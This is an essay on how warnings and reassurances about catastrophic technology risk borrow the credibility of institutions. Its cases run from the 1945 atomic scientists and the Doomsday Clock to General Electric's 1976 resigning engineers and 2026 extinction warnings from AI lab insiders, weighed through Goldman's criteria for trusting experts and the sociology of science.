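# Borrowed institutional credibility in arguments about catastrophic technology risk

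## What it means to borrow an institution's credibility

A claim has borrowed credibility when listeners believe it because of an institution's standing, without having checked the argument. This is common in public debate about technologies that might cause a catastrophe, including nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, fossil fuels and artificial intelligence (AI). Hardly anyone can work through the evidence on these dangers alone, so people who warn of them and people who play them down both appeal to bodies known for making or certifying things that work: NASA, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the nuclear weapons laboratories, the regulators of aircraft and reactors, and recently the technical staff of AI companies. The scientists who built the atomic bomb and then began to warn about it are an early and well-documented example.

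### The atomic scientists, 1945–47

By the spring of 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, had nearly finished one. On June 1 a government panel called the Interim Committee concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory heard of this and formed a committee under the physicist James Franck. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed that the United States first show the weapon to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. They warned that without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration.

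The seven signers said they did "not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". They asked for a hearing because they understood the science and had lived for years with a danger the public had never heard of. But they more or less had to discuss policy, and most of the report is about policy matters such as Russian intentions, the mood of the American public, and the rationing of uranium ore.

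The forecasts by Franck's committee were uneven. The committee gave other nations three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. It was far too cautious about the bomb itself. The June text placed a weapon equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but physicists in New Mexico set off an explosion of about that size five weeks after the committee finished. The edited version published later, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), changed the wording to "at present". The Chicago laboratory worked on reactors and plutonium, and other people designed the bomb.

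None of these efforts succeeded during the war. In July Leo Szilard, one of the seven, and 68 other project scientists wrote to President Truman to argue against dropping the bomb on Japan, but that failed too, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. After Hiroshima the scientists found large audiences. *Organizational Dynamics of Atomic Scientists*, a thesis on the movement, contrasts the wartime memoranda, most of which never became public, with the public appeal and political influence of the national organisations that followed. Some of the secrecy had lifted by then, and during the war the scientists had no lawful way to address the public, so the change may not be due only to the prestige they gained once the bomb had visibly worked.

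The Manhattan Project scientists' first fight was over the May–Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have let military officers run atomic energy. Its sponsor in the House of Representatives allowed a single day of hearings. The scientists went to Washington, formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists with a small office and one secretary, and won a second day. An admiring article, quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, called them "awesome creatures indeed to have built the bomb". This praise for their physics helped them in an argument about who should sit on a commission. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and in August 1946 he signed a law that put atomic energy under civilian control. The project's standing had also helped the bill's supporters. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, testified for the bill. Vannevar Bush, the head of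 wartime research, leaned the same way, and Robert Oppenheimer at first saw no pressing problem.

The Federation of Atomic Scientists renamed itself the Federation of American Scientists in early 1946 and had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*. *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965) describes the three parts of the movement's message: there could be no monopoly on the bomb, there was no effective defence against it, and an arms race would probably destroy civilization. A physicist is well placed to say that other countries can build a bomb and that no shield will stop it, but judging whether rival governments would end up using their bombs requires knowledge of governments.

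The scientists lost the larger campaign for international control of atomic energy. They raised too little money to expand beyond radio, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) also faults them for giving listeners nothing to do. Better publicity might not have saved the campaign, because relations with the Soviet Union were already worsening.

The movement's most lasting product is the image of the Doomsday Clock. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* began publishing in December 1945, and in 1947 its editors wanted a cover in the style of *Life*. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, they had little money, and the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a project physicist, worked without pay. She drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight. She chose seven because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through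 Time*.

The Bulletin's Science and Security Board now sets the Doomsday Clock every year, in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. On January 27, 2026, the board moved the Clock forward four seconds. It now stood at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The board's statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), covers nuclear arms, climate change, new hazards in the life sciences and AI. The page for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue still showed the Clock at 85 seconds.

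It is hard to say what 85 seconds means. The Bulletin's staff explained, in answers that Transcend reposted, that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool". *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, in Scientific American, criticizes its "faux precision", since the Clock "doesn't actually measure anything". Both points are fair, and together they make the Clock an unusually clear example of borrowed credibility. A reader can check each of the board's reasons, such as whether a treaty has expired, but nobody can check the step from those reasons to 85 seconds rather than 95. For that step, the reader can rely only on the board's standing, which draws on the memory of the people who built the bomb.

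### What counts as borrowing

An engineering institution is a body whose standing rests on building, operating or certifying technical systems, such as a weapons laboratory, a safety regulator or an AI developer. The lending institution is whichever body supplies the standing in a given case, whether or not it agreed to. The Manhattan Project had not agreed to lend its standing to the Franck Report, and its officials censored the text, as the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) discusses in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. They inked out one whole sentence, and where the scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, they changed "million" to "thousand".

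A claim stops relying on an institution's credibility once listeners check it themselves. An engineer who works through a calculation and finds it sound believes it on its merits, whoever wrote it. Few listeners can check a risk estimate (a stated probability of a defined harm over a defined period) this way.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), agreed and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. His estimate specifies a probability, a harm and a period, but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". They also thought it reckless not to take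 the insiders seriously, because insiders see models that the public has not seen.

To check Hubinger's figure, a reader would need access to unreleased models, the skill to test them, and a view of both how fast they will improve and how rival companies and governments will behave. Almost nobody has all of these, and AI laboratories are not especially good at predicting how companies and governments will behave. A reader who sets the figure aside still has to trust someone. VandeHei and Allen also relay the critics' charge that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that suits them. A reader who dismisses the warning on that ground is relying on the critics' reading of the companies' motives, which is no easier to check.

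### Four ways of doing it

Speakers borrow in four main ways:

- Endorsement: people of standing put their signatures to a claim, as Szilard's 68 co-signers did in 1945 and as AI researchers and executives did in 2023 with a one-sentence statement on extinction.
- Affiliation: listeners give weight to the speaker's employer or degree, as they did with Coxon and Hubinger.
- Method and vocabulary: a speaker takes over the procedures or terms of an established safety field, as when an AI company presents a "safety case" (a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) or sorts its models by "safety level", much as biologists sort laboratories that handle pathogens.
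- Comparison: a speaker sets the new technology beside a bridge, an aeroplane or a reactor, as David Robinson did in October 2026 after leaving OpenAI, when he urged the AI industry to copy the safeguards of aviation and nuclear power.

A sceptic should check different things in each case. For a list of signatures, the sceptic should check who signed and how much the sentence commits them to. For an employer's name, the sceptic should ask whether the speaker's job had anything to do with the claim. A technical term gives the claim some support if somebody did the work the term stands for, and a comparison does if the two things could fail in similar ways.

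In practice the forms occur together. Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* relied on a comparison, while the news reports led with his former employer. The reports disagreed about his role there. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg story, says he led transparency work on the safety team. The summary of Chen's (2026) Engadget article, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, calls him the company's "former safety lead", and the headline of Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (2026) calls him an "Ex-OpenAI engineer". Nothing suggests that Robinson asked for either title, so journalists who report a warning can do some of the borrowing themselves.

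Robinson's comparison also included an argument that readers can assess without knowing where he used to work. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", whereas he wanted releases of the most advanced models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Learning from failures is a poor plan if one failure could be the last.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some borrow a method. One proposal would have AI developers follow "affirmative safety", a principle of nuclear regulation that requires developers to show that certain risks stay below preset thresholds. Others cite a precedent to make a proposal sound less outlandish. For example, an international monopoly over the computing power behind advanced AI seems less far-fetched because Niels Bohr seriously proposed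 international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt.

Hatz collects substantial objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and no event has produced a consensus on AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz replies that many of these authors are not copying nuclear policy. They use the history for its vocabulary, for its failures, or to get a bold idea discussed, and none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. That seems right, but a precedent that helps get a proposal discussed has no bearing on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

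### Why catastrophic risks invite borrowing

A passenger who boards an airliner also trusts institutions without checking their work, but other people track the results. Airlines fly tens of millions of flights a year and investigators count the crashes, so if a regulator certified bad aircraft, crashes would reveal it.

A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no past cases to study, and the years without one put only a loose limit on its probability. If a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the chance of *N* years without it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The highest *p* that gives at least a 5% chance of such a run is roughly 3/*N*. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which makes *N* about 81, so at that standard the record rules out only yearly chances above roughly 3.7%, or about 30% over a decade. It therefore can't settle a disagreement between someone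 who puts the chance of nuclear use in the next ten years at one in ten thousand and someone who puts it at one in four. There are not yet any years to count for an AI system capable of permanently escaping human control.

Analysts can fill the gap by combining the failure rates of a system's parts, where those parts have a history of failing, by reasoning from near misses, or by asking experts for their best guess. All of these methods involve judgement, and the less data there is, the more the final number depends on it. Whose judgement it is then becomes a large part of the argument.

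The gap is just as useful to people who reassure. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by an MIT professor, found the risk from American nuclear power plants to be very small, but there was no long record of reactor disasters to check that estimate against either. An AI company that presents a safety case for its newest model is borrowing credibility from reactor engineers to argue that the model is safe. Any test we apply to a physicist who warns of catastrophe should apply equally to one who says the risk is small.

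### Four views and four disputes

People who have studied this kind of borrowing disagree about what it amounts to. Some hold that institutional backing is evidence, because a body with a record of getting hard technical things right, or with a lot to lose by being wrong, is a better guide to danger than a stranger. Sociologists of science focus on where the authority comes from, and describe how scientists build and defend it in public by marking off who counts as an expert. Other writers worry that prestigious experts who define a danger also decide which questions about it get asked. Safety engineers complain more narrowly that newcomers use their technical terms without doing the work behind them.

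These views differ on four questions. Does the institution's expertise cover the claim, given that building a bomb and foreseeing a war take different skills? Does borrowing credibility persuade anyone? When does it damage the warning, the speaker or the institution? And does argument about who is speaking displace argument about the risk estimates?

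## The case for treating institutional backing as evidence

The basic case for deference is that people who work on a technology have information that outsiders lack. Someone who refuses to take anything on an institution's word still has to decide what to believe about reactors, viruses and AI, but without that information. An engineer at a reactor company has seen test results, failed parts and disagreements between colleagues that an outsider will never see, and the engineer's opinion partly reflects them. A listener who ignores that opinion because it is not an argument misses what the engineer learned from them.

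The philosopher John Hardwig held that laypeople rely on experts blindly because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a layperson can have good reasons to think that a speaker knows a claim is true without having any idea why it is true. He imagines a driver sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of passing vehicles. The driver can reasonably believe the descriptions. If the driver then looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, the driver no longer has reason to believe the descriptions, even without having checked any of them.

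### Goldman's five tests

Goldman concentrates on the hard case, in which two experts contradict each other and the listener cannot judge the subject. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who assess experts think of them, which includes degrees, licences and posts
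- interests and biases that could affect what each of them says
- their track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a layperson, who often cannot tell whether the premises are true. But a layperson can notice which expert answers objections and which does not, and take that as a sign of who knows more. Goldman calls this inference delicate, because a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

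Credentials are a form of agreement, because a university that awards a degree is agreeing that the graduate has learned what the field takes to be true. If the whole field is wrong, its degrees don't protect against its errors. Goldman worries that a research community may habitually exaggerate its evidence to win funding, and that outsiders will have trouble noticing. This could happen among people who study AI risk as easily as among people who build reactors.

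Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Hardly anyone today can check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about eclipses. Technological feats are especially convincing because there are countless ways to fail to land a spacecraft on the moon, and nobody succeeds by guessing. People with a proven record can also vouch for those they train, so a layperson can extend some trust to experts with no public record of their own.

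That is a good defence of engineering institutions, whose successes are public and hard to fake. It also limits the credibility they can lend to claims about catastrophic risk, because a record of landing spacecraft doesn't show skill at forecasting, and nobody can build up a record of correctly predicting human extinction.

### How much an endorsement is worth

Probability theory puts these tests on a common scale. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and then an institution endorses it. How much the listener should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the endorsement would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

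Suppose the institution would endorse the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, making an endorsement three times as likely if the claim is true. If 100 of 1,000 similar claims are true, the institution endorses 60 of those and 180 of the 900 false ones. Since 60 of its 240 endorsements are correct, an endorsement should raise the listener's belief from 10% to 25%. In odds, this multiplies 1 to 9 by three, giving 3 to 9. A second endorsement of the same quality, reached independently, raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%.

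The institution's silence is also evidence. It would say nothing about 40 of the true claims and 720 of the false ones, so a listener who expected to hear from it and didn't should lower their confidence in the claim to about 5%.

Goldman proves that a second endorser may add nothing at all. The ratio for two endorsers, X and Y, is the ratio for X multiplied by another one:

P(Y agrees, given that X endorsed and the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X endorsed and the claim is false)

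A disciple who believes whatever X believes will agree whether X is right or wrong, so this second ratio is 1 and the listener learns nothing new. The same is true of someone who agrees with X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right. Y's opinion has weight only if Y had some chance of catching a mistake by X, either by running a separate experiment or by checking X's reasoning for flaws.

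An endorsement also provides no evidence for a claim if the endorser would have given it whether or not the claim was true. Endorsements from a campaigner who signs every alarming petition, or from a press office that calls every product safe, have a likelihood ratio of 1.

| What the listener learns | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 10% |
| One endorsement, three times likelier if the claim is true | 3 | 25% |
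| A second endorsement, independent of the first | 3 | 50% |
| A second endorsement that copies the first | 1 | 25% |
| A single endorsement that would have come anyway | 1 | 10% |

In real disputes nobody knows these ratios, and people start with different estimates. A listener who starts at 1% reaches only about 3% after one good endorsement and 8% after two. Two sensible people can therefore hear the same experts, give them the same weight and still disagree.

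### The 2023 statement on extinction

The best-known endorsement in the AI debate is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in 2023. It says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A congressman, a climate scientist, an emeritus Harvard professor best known for constitutional law, and Bill Gates also signed. According to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the centre, a non-profit, confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact.

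The sentence commits its signers only to the claims that there is some risk of extinction and that reducing it deserves high priority. They give no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and they do not ask for a law or a pause. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could sign it, as could someone who puts it at one in two, because even the smaller chance would justify a great deal of effort. The word "alongside" could mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war or only that it belongs on the same list.

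The centre's stated aims were to open up discussion and to make it widely known that many experts took the severe risks seriously. The statement did this well, and after 2023 nobody could reasonably say that only cranks worried about extinction. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, and adding names strengthens that evidence less than it seems to. If each of ten signatures independently tripled the odds, together they would raise a reader's confidence from 10% to above 99.9%, which is more than any petition should. But many of the signers had read the same arguments, and some worked together. The climate scientist and the law professor presumably signed because they found AI researchers convincing, so their names mostly repeat opinions already on the list.

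### Three engineers leave General Electric

Signing a statement takes little sacrifice. A costly signal, such as giving up a good job, is an act that is more credible because it would require a large sacrifice from someone who did not mean it. That sacrifice makes false endorsements rarer, which raises the ratio described above.

On February 2, 1976, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose to campaign for a ballot measure that would curb new reactors in California. An article in Time's *Environment* section called them the San Jose Three. They had the right credentials, since Hubbard had designed control rooms, Minor had been responsible for safety and control systems at many plants, and Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group that reviewed the devices for containing radiation. They also resigned with no certainty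 of being able to support their families, according to *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Bridenbaugh by Committee to Bridge the Gap, which campaigned with him.

Nobody seems to have doubted the three men's sincerity, but their independence from one another is more doubtful. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that taught reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh told Time that its classes might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards. They made their decision in December and planned the announcement with another member, James Burch, who ran an anti-nuclear campaign. Three resignations organised together are weaker evidence than three separate ones, though each man still had to give up his salary.

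General Electric replied that hundreds of people in the industry were convinced that reactors could be made safe. The reply has the same weakness, because many people who worked in the industry would probably have said so whether or not it was true.

The engineers' claims also went well beyond their jobs. Minor (1976) wrote in his resignation letter that reactors and nuclear weapons were "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet". As a manager of control and instrumentation, he was well placed to judge whether control systems could prevent a major accident, but he had no special authority on terrorism, the world's uranium supply or the health of thousands of future generations, which the letter also covers.

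*Time* reported that the three offered no new arguments at their press conference, and a company spokesman denied that they had ever raised broad concerns with management. But according to the obituary, Bridenbaugh had already tried and failed to get General Electric, the regulator and the plants' operators to deal with a specific problem. He was responsible for the safety of the Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material if the core melts, and had concluded that nobody had shown it could withstand the forces of an accident. The resignations at least let other people examine the dispute. Congress opened hearings sixteen days later, and the record, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), runs to nearly 1,800 pages.

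In 2011 three General Electric-designed reactors melted down at Fukushima, and their containments failed. Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* credited Bridenbaugh and his colleagues with foreseeing this. That supports Bridenbaugh's credibility on containment strength, which was his job. A tsunami had knocked out the plant's power, so the accident is weak evidence of how often reactors melt down on their own, and it is no evidence of a danger to all life on the planet.

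### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon's warning reached far more people than the engineers' did. In posts on September 8, 2026, Coxon, 27, said he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected systems that could soon "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The public will be able to check those two predictions, unlike a prediction of extinction.

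His most quoted line is about how soon the people building AI fear it could kill everyone. He has worked beside them, so he is an excellent witness to what they think, though whether they are right is a separate question.

Coxon told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he could gain if frightening talk makes investors keener on the whole industry, as some critics think it does. Even so, giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he means what he says.

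It can't show that he is right, because people often make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. It also doesn't settle how to interpret him. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. That is much milder than saying the company is not acting responsibly.

### Who backed him and who did not

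Several insiders quickly confirmed what Coxon had said about their beliefs. Hubinger did so in the post in which he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Hubinger leads the team that is supposed to produce the plan, so he had an obvious reason not to admit this. The admission is therefore more informative than his agreement with Coxon.

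Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the more senior employees at AI developers were generally more worried, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Perhaps people worry more as they learn more. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that presents itself as more safety-minded. If the people who joined them early were already worried, its senior employees would tend to be worried whatever the models were like.

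Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that most people could die. His government post makes him look like an outside check on the companies, but he is only partly independent of them. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, notes that he wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016 with Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI had also just announced that he was joining the board of its foundation. Still, he based his statement on the recent speed of progress, so he was doing more than repeating Coxon.

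These replies leave little doubt that many people at the leading laboratories believe extinction is possible. Not all of them share Hubinger's estimate. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know what his probability of literal extinction was, though he found the pace of development terrifying. The replies are weaker evidence that the belief is true, because the people who hold it have been reading and talking to one another for years.

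The statements also differed in how much the speaker had given up. Coxon had walked away from his shares. Drake Thomas of Anthropic promised to "burn my equity to the ground" for a one-point improvement in humanity's chances, and Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once Anthropic sold shares to the public. The question is fair, since nobody can offer Thomas that trade.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected the warning two days after Coxon posted it, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). He called it a "doom loop" and said that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could mitigate the harms. Michael directs the military's adoption of AI. He had also led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, according to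 杨, in *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. The talks had collapsed, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and the two sides were in court. A listener could have predicted his answer without knowing anything about AI, so it should not change anyone's mind much. He also did not answer Hubinger's point that no plan for superintelligence exists.

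Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, is a better witness for the sceptics. He said that cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks but that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. His doubt is more credible because he frequently criticises AI companies.

### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Fortune notes that sceptics have long suspected companies of giving such warnings to create that impression, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has an extra motive to give these warnings, since it has built its reputation on being more careful than its competitors.

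Altman's record gives the suspicion some support. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, when OpenAI had a hugely popular product, he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. A cynic will conclude that he used fear to attract money and talent to a new safety-minded laboratory, then dropped it when it became inconvenient. He may also have changed his mind or followed legal advice. In any case, he talked less about extinction once he had something to sell, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear sold AI products.

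The chiefs of most large technology companies never joined in the talk of extinction from AI. Elon Musk was the main exception. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, told *The New Yorker* that the technology was no different from how microwaves work. If talk of extinction reliably made AI businesses more valuable, Huang would have had a strong reason to join in.

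OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a 2024 California bill with binding safety rules for the largest models. This counts against the related charge that the companies want regulation that would shut out smaller rivals.

This evidence is enough to refute the idea that the whole industry is running a fear campaign. An individual company could still have a commercial motive, because a warning that would hurt Nvidia could help Anthropic, whose customers may like a supplier that worries about risk. But Coxon's posts also led David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, to call for Anthropic's share sale to be put on hold until somebody had investigated the claims, which no marketing department would have wanted.

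The cancer-drug study is a useful comparison because company-sponsored research rarely finds against the company's drug, so readers should take notice when it does. A developer's warning about its own models looks like one of those rare unfavourable results. The marketing objection is that such a warning actually promotes the developer. That is hard to rule out for a chief executive's general remarks about awesome power, but much less plausible for Hubinger's admission, which gives customers and investors no reason to buy anything.

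Someone who ignores Sam Altman's warnings because he runs OpenAI should also ignore Jensen Huang's reassurances, since his company, Nvidia, profits from the same AI boom.

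## How technical institutions build and defend their authority

Sociologists of science ask how some people came to count as experts, whereas Goldman asked when a layperson is right to trust one. They treat an institution's authority as something people worked to get and must keep working to hold, and they study that work whether or not the institution is right. For example, NASA's moon landings gave it a say on other questions only because somebody persuaded the public that landing on the moon had some bearing on those questions.

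### Boundary work

Philosophers have long tried to define what separates science from everything else. Karl Popper defined a scientific theory as one that evidence could in principle refute. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead studied how scientists distinguish science from non-science in practice, when money, jobs or a chance to be heard depend on it. He used the term "boundary work" for their efforts to win or protect authority by marking some people and claims as scientific and others as not.

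His first case is John Tyndall, a physicist who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. Paid posts for scientists were scarce, and Tyndall competed with the churches and engineers for public respect. The churches had great influence over education, and the government still answered cattle plague and cholera with national days of prayer. Engineers had built the railways and telegraphs, and many Britons thought science had contributed little to that work.

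When Tyndall argued against the clergy, he said that science was useful and limited to observable facts. He backed a proposal to have the nation pray for one hospital and compare its death rates before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. When he argued against the engineers, he said nearly the opposite, that scientists looked behind the facts for their causes and that science needed no more practical justification than Homer's *Iliad*. He said brewers had learned from experience how to make beer but couldn't explain why a batch went sour.

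Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is both practical and theoretical and Tyndall stressed whichever side helped his case. The strategy did not always work. He advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses from 1866, but the board preferred the advice of its engineers, who already held official posts and had built the lighthouses. He resigned in protest in 1882.

Anatomists in Edinburgh in the early 1800s used boundary work to keep a rival out. Phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and until about 1820 the public regarded their leader, George Combe, as a real scientist. Combe held that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men. When the philosopher William Hamilton measured it and found it larger in women, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton challenged him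 to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts had already made up their minds, told his audiences to look for themselves, and compared himself to Galileo. He failed to get a university chair, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh hardly ever discussed phrenology.

The anatomists were right to reject phrenology's claims about bumps on the skull, but they also had posts and reputations to protect. Except for Hamilton's measurements, they could have used the same tactics against an outsider who was right.

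Gieryn's third case concerns independence. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publication because they thought the Soviet Union was exploiting American research. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that there was little worth restricting, since university research produced basic knowledge rather than instructions for building hardware. The same panel wrote that American technology depended on this research, and hinted that the government was underfunding it. The two claims are compatible, but the panel emphasized the distinction between basic and applied science when arguing against controls and played it down when seeking money.

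Gieryn concludes that professions do boundary work when they want to move into new territory, shut out competitors or keep outsiders from regulating them. All three happen in arguments about catastrophe. Franck's committee disclaimed any authority on policy and then wrote mostly about policy, which let physicists enter politics while still speaking as physicists. When Emil Michael of the Pentagon called Coxon's warning a "doom loop", he was treating it as something serious people need not answer. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on precautions for genetic engineering and kept the rule-making largely in their own hands.

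### Why true claims need credible speakers

Shapin (1995), in *Cordelia's Love*, took Cordelia from *King Lear* as a model of the scientist who expects the truth to be enough. When Lear asks his three daughters to declare their love before he divides his kingdom, two flatter him and are rewarded, while Cordelia tells him the plain truth and gets nothing. The lesson, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books summarised it, is that validity does not equal credibility.

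Shapin's starting point is that people can check very little for themselves. As an essay on Shapin in History News Network explains, a chemist who doubts that a bottle contains ethanol can test it, but then has to trust whoever made the testing equipment, and nobody could follow this chain of trust to its end. Listeners therefore also judge whether the person making a claim is the right sort of witness, speaking in the right sort of language. They disagree about what the right sort is, so a manner that impresses a committee of engineers may sound evasive to people at a town meeting.

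Dale Bridenbaugh's technical case against the Mark I containment was unwelcome at General Electric, where he worked. His case didn't change when he resigned, but it reached a large audience only afterwards.

*Science on Stage* (Hilgartner, 2000) compared three National Academy of Sciences reports on diet and health, and described the academy as a theatre company. Committees argue in private, and the public gets one finished text in a single confident voice. In Times Higher Education's *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, Hilgartner explained that advisory bodies carefully manage what their audiences see and keep the rest backstage. Critics who want to damage a report therefore try to expose what was hidden, by leaking drafts or by looking into who sat on the committee and who pays them.

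One of Hilgartner's three cases was a revision of the Recommended Dietary Allowances, the official figures for how much of each nutrient people need. In 1985 the academy declined to publish it because the committee and its reviewers could not agree. Newspapers had already reported what was in the draft, so the public got a rare view of disagreement among eminent nutritionists about vitamins.

Critics have continued to challenge how the National Academy of Sciences chooses and runs its committees. Benowitz, in *Suit Puts Focus On Advisory Panel Consensus-Building*, reported on a lawsuit that might have forced the academy to open committee proceedings to the public. In 1997 Congress let the academy keep deliberating in private but required it to name committee members and gather evidence in open meetings. More recently, Gremillion (2024), in *Corporate Capture of the National Academies of Sciences?*,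 attacked the academy's choice of experts for a study of alcohol and health.

Private deliberation makes it easier for experts to change their minds, but it also makes a unanimous report hard to interpret. If the committee would have produced a unanimous text however much its members disagreed, readers cannot infer anything from the unanimity.

### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how engineers came to know the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California to an atoll in the Pacific. In a war they would have flown over the Arctic, where gravity is slightly different, and nobody had ever fired one along that route. Any figure for wartime accuracy therefore depended on the assumption that the tests were similar enough to wartime flights.

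MacKenzie found that people's confidence in such figures depended on how far they were from the work, a pattern he returned to in *The Certainty Trough* (1998). The guidance engineers knew how many assumptions they had made and were fairly uncertain. People who were committed to the missiles but did not produce the figures, such as officers and officials who relied on them, were much less uncertain, and they form the trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance. Outsiders who distrusted the whole programme, or who wanted the money for bombers, were very uncertain.

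Loyal users of a technology do much of the borrowing of institutional credibility. A minister or press officer who quotes an engineer's estimate usually leaves out the engineer's doubts, and may never have heard them. Warnings can lose their caveats in the same way, as when people who have never trained a model repeat Hubinger's 10% estimate as if somebody had measured it.

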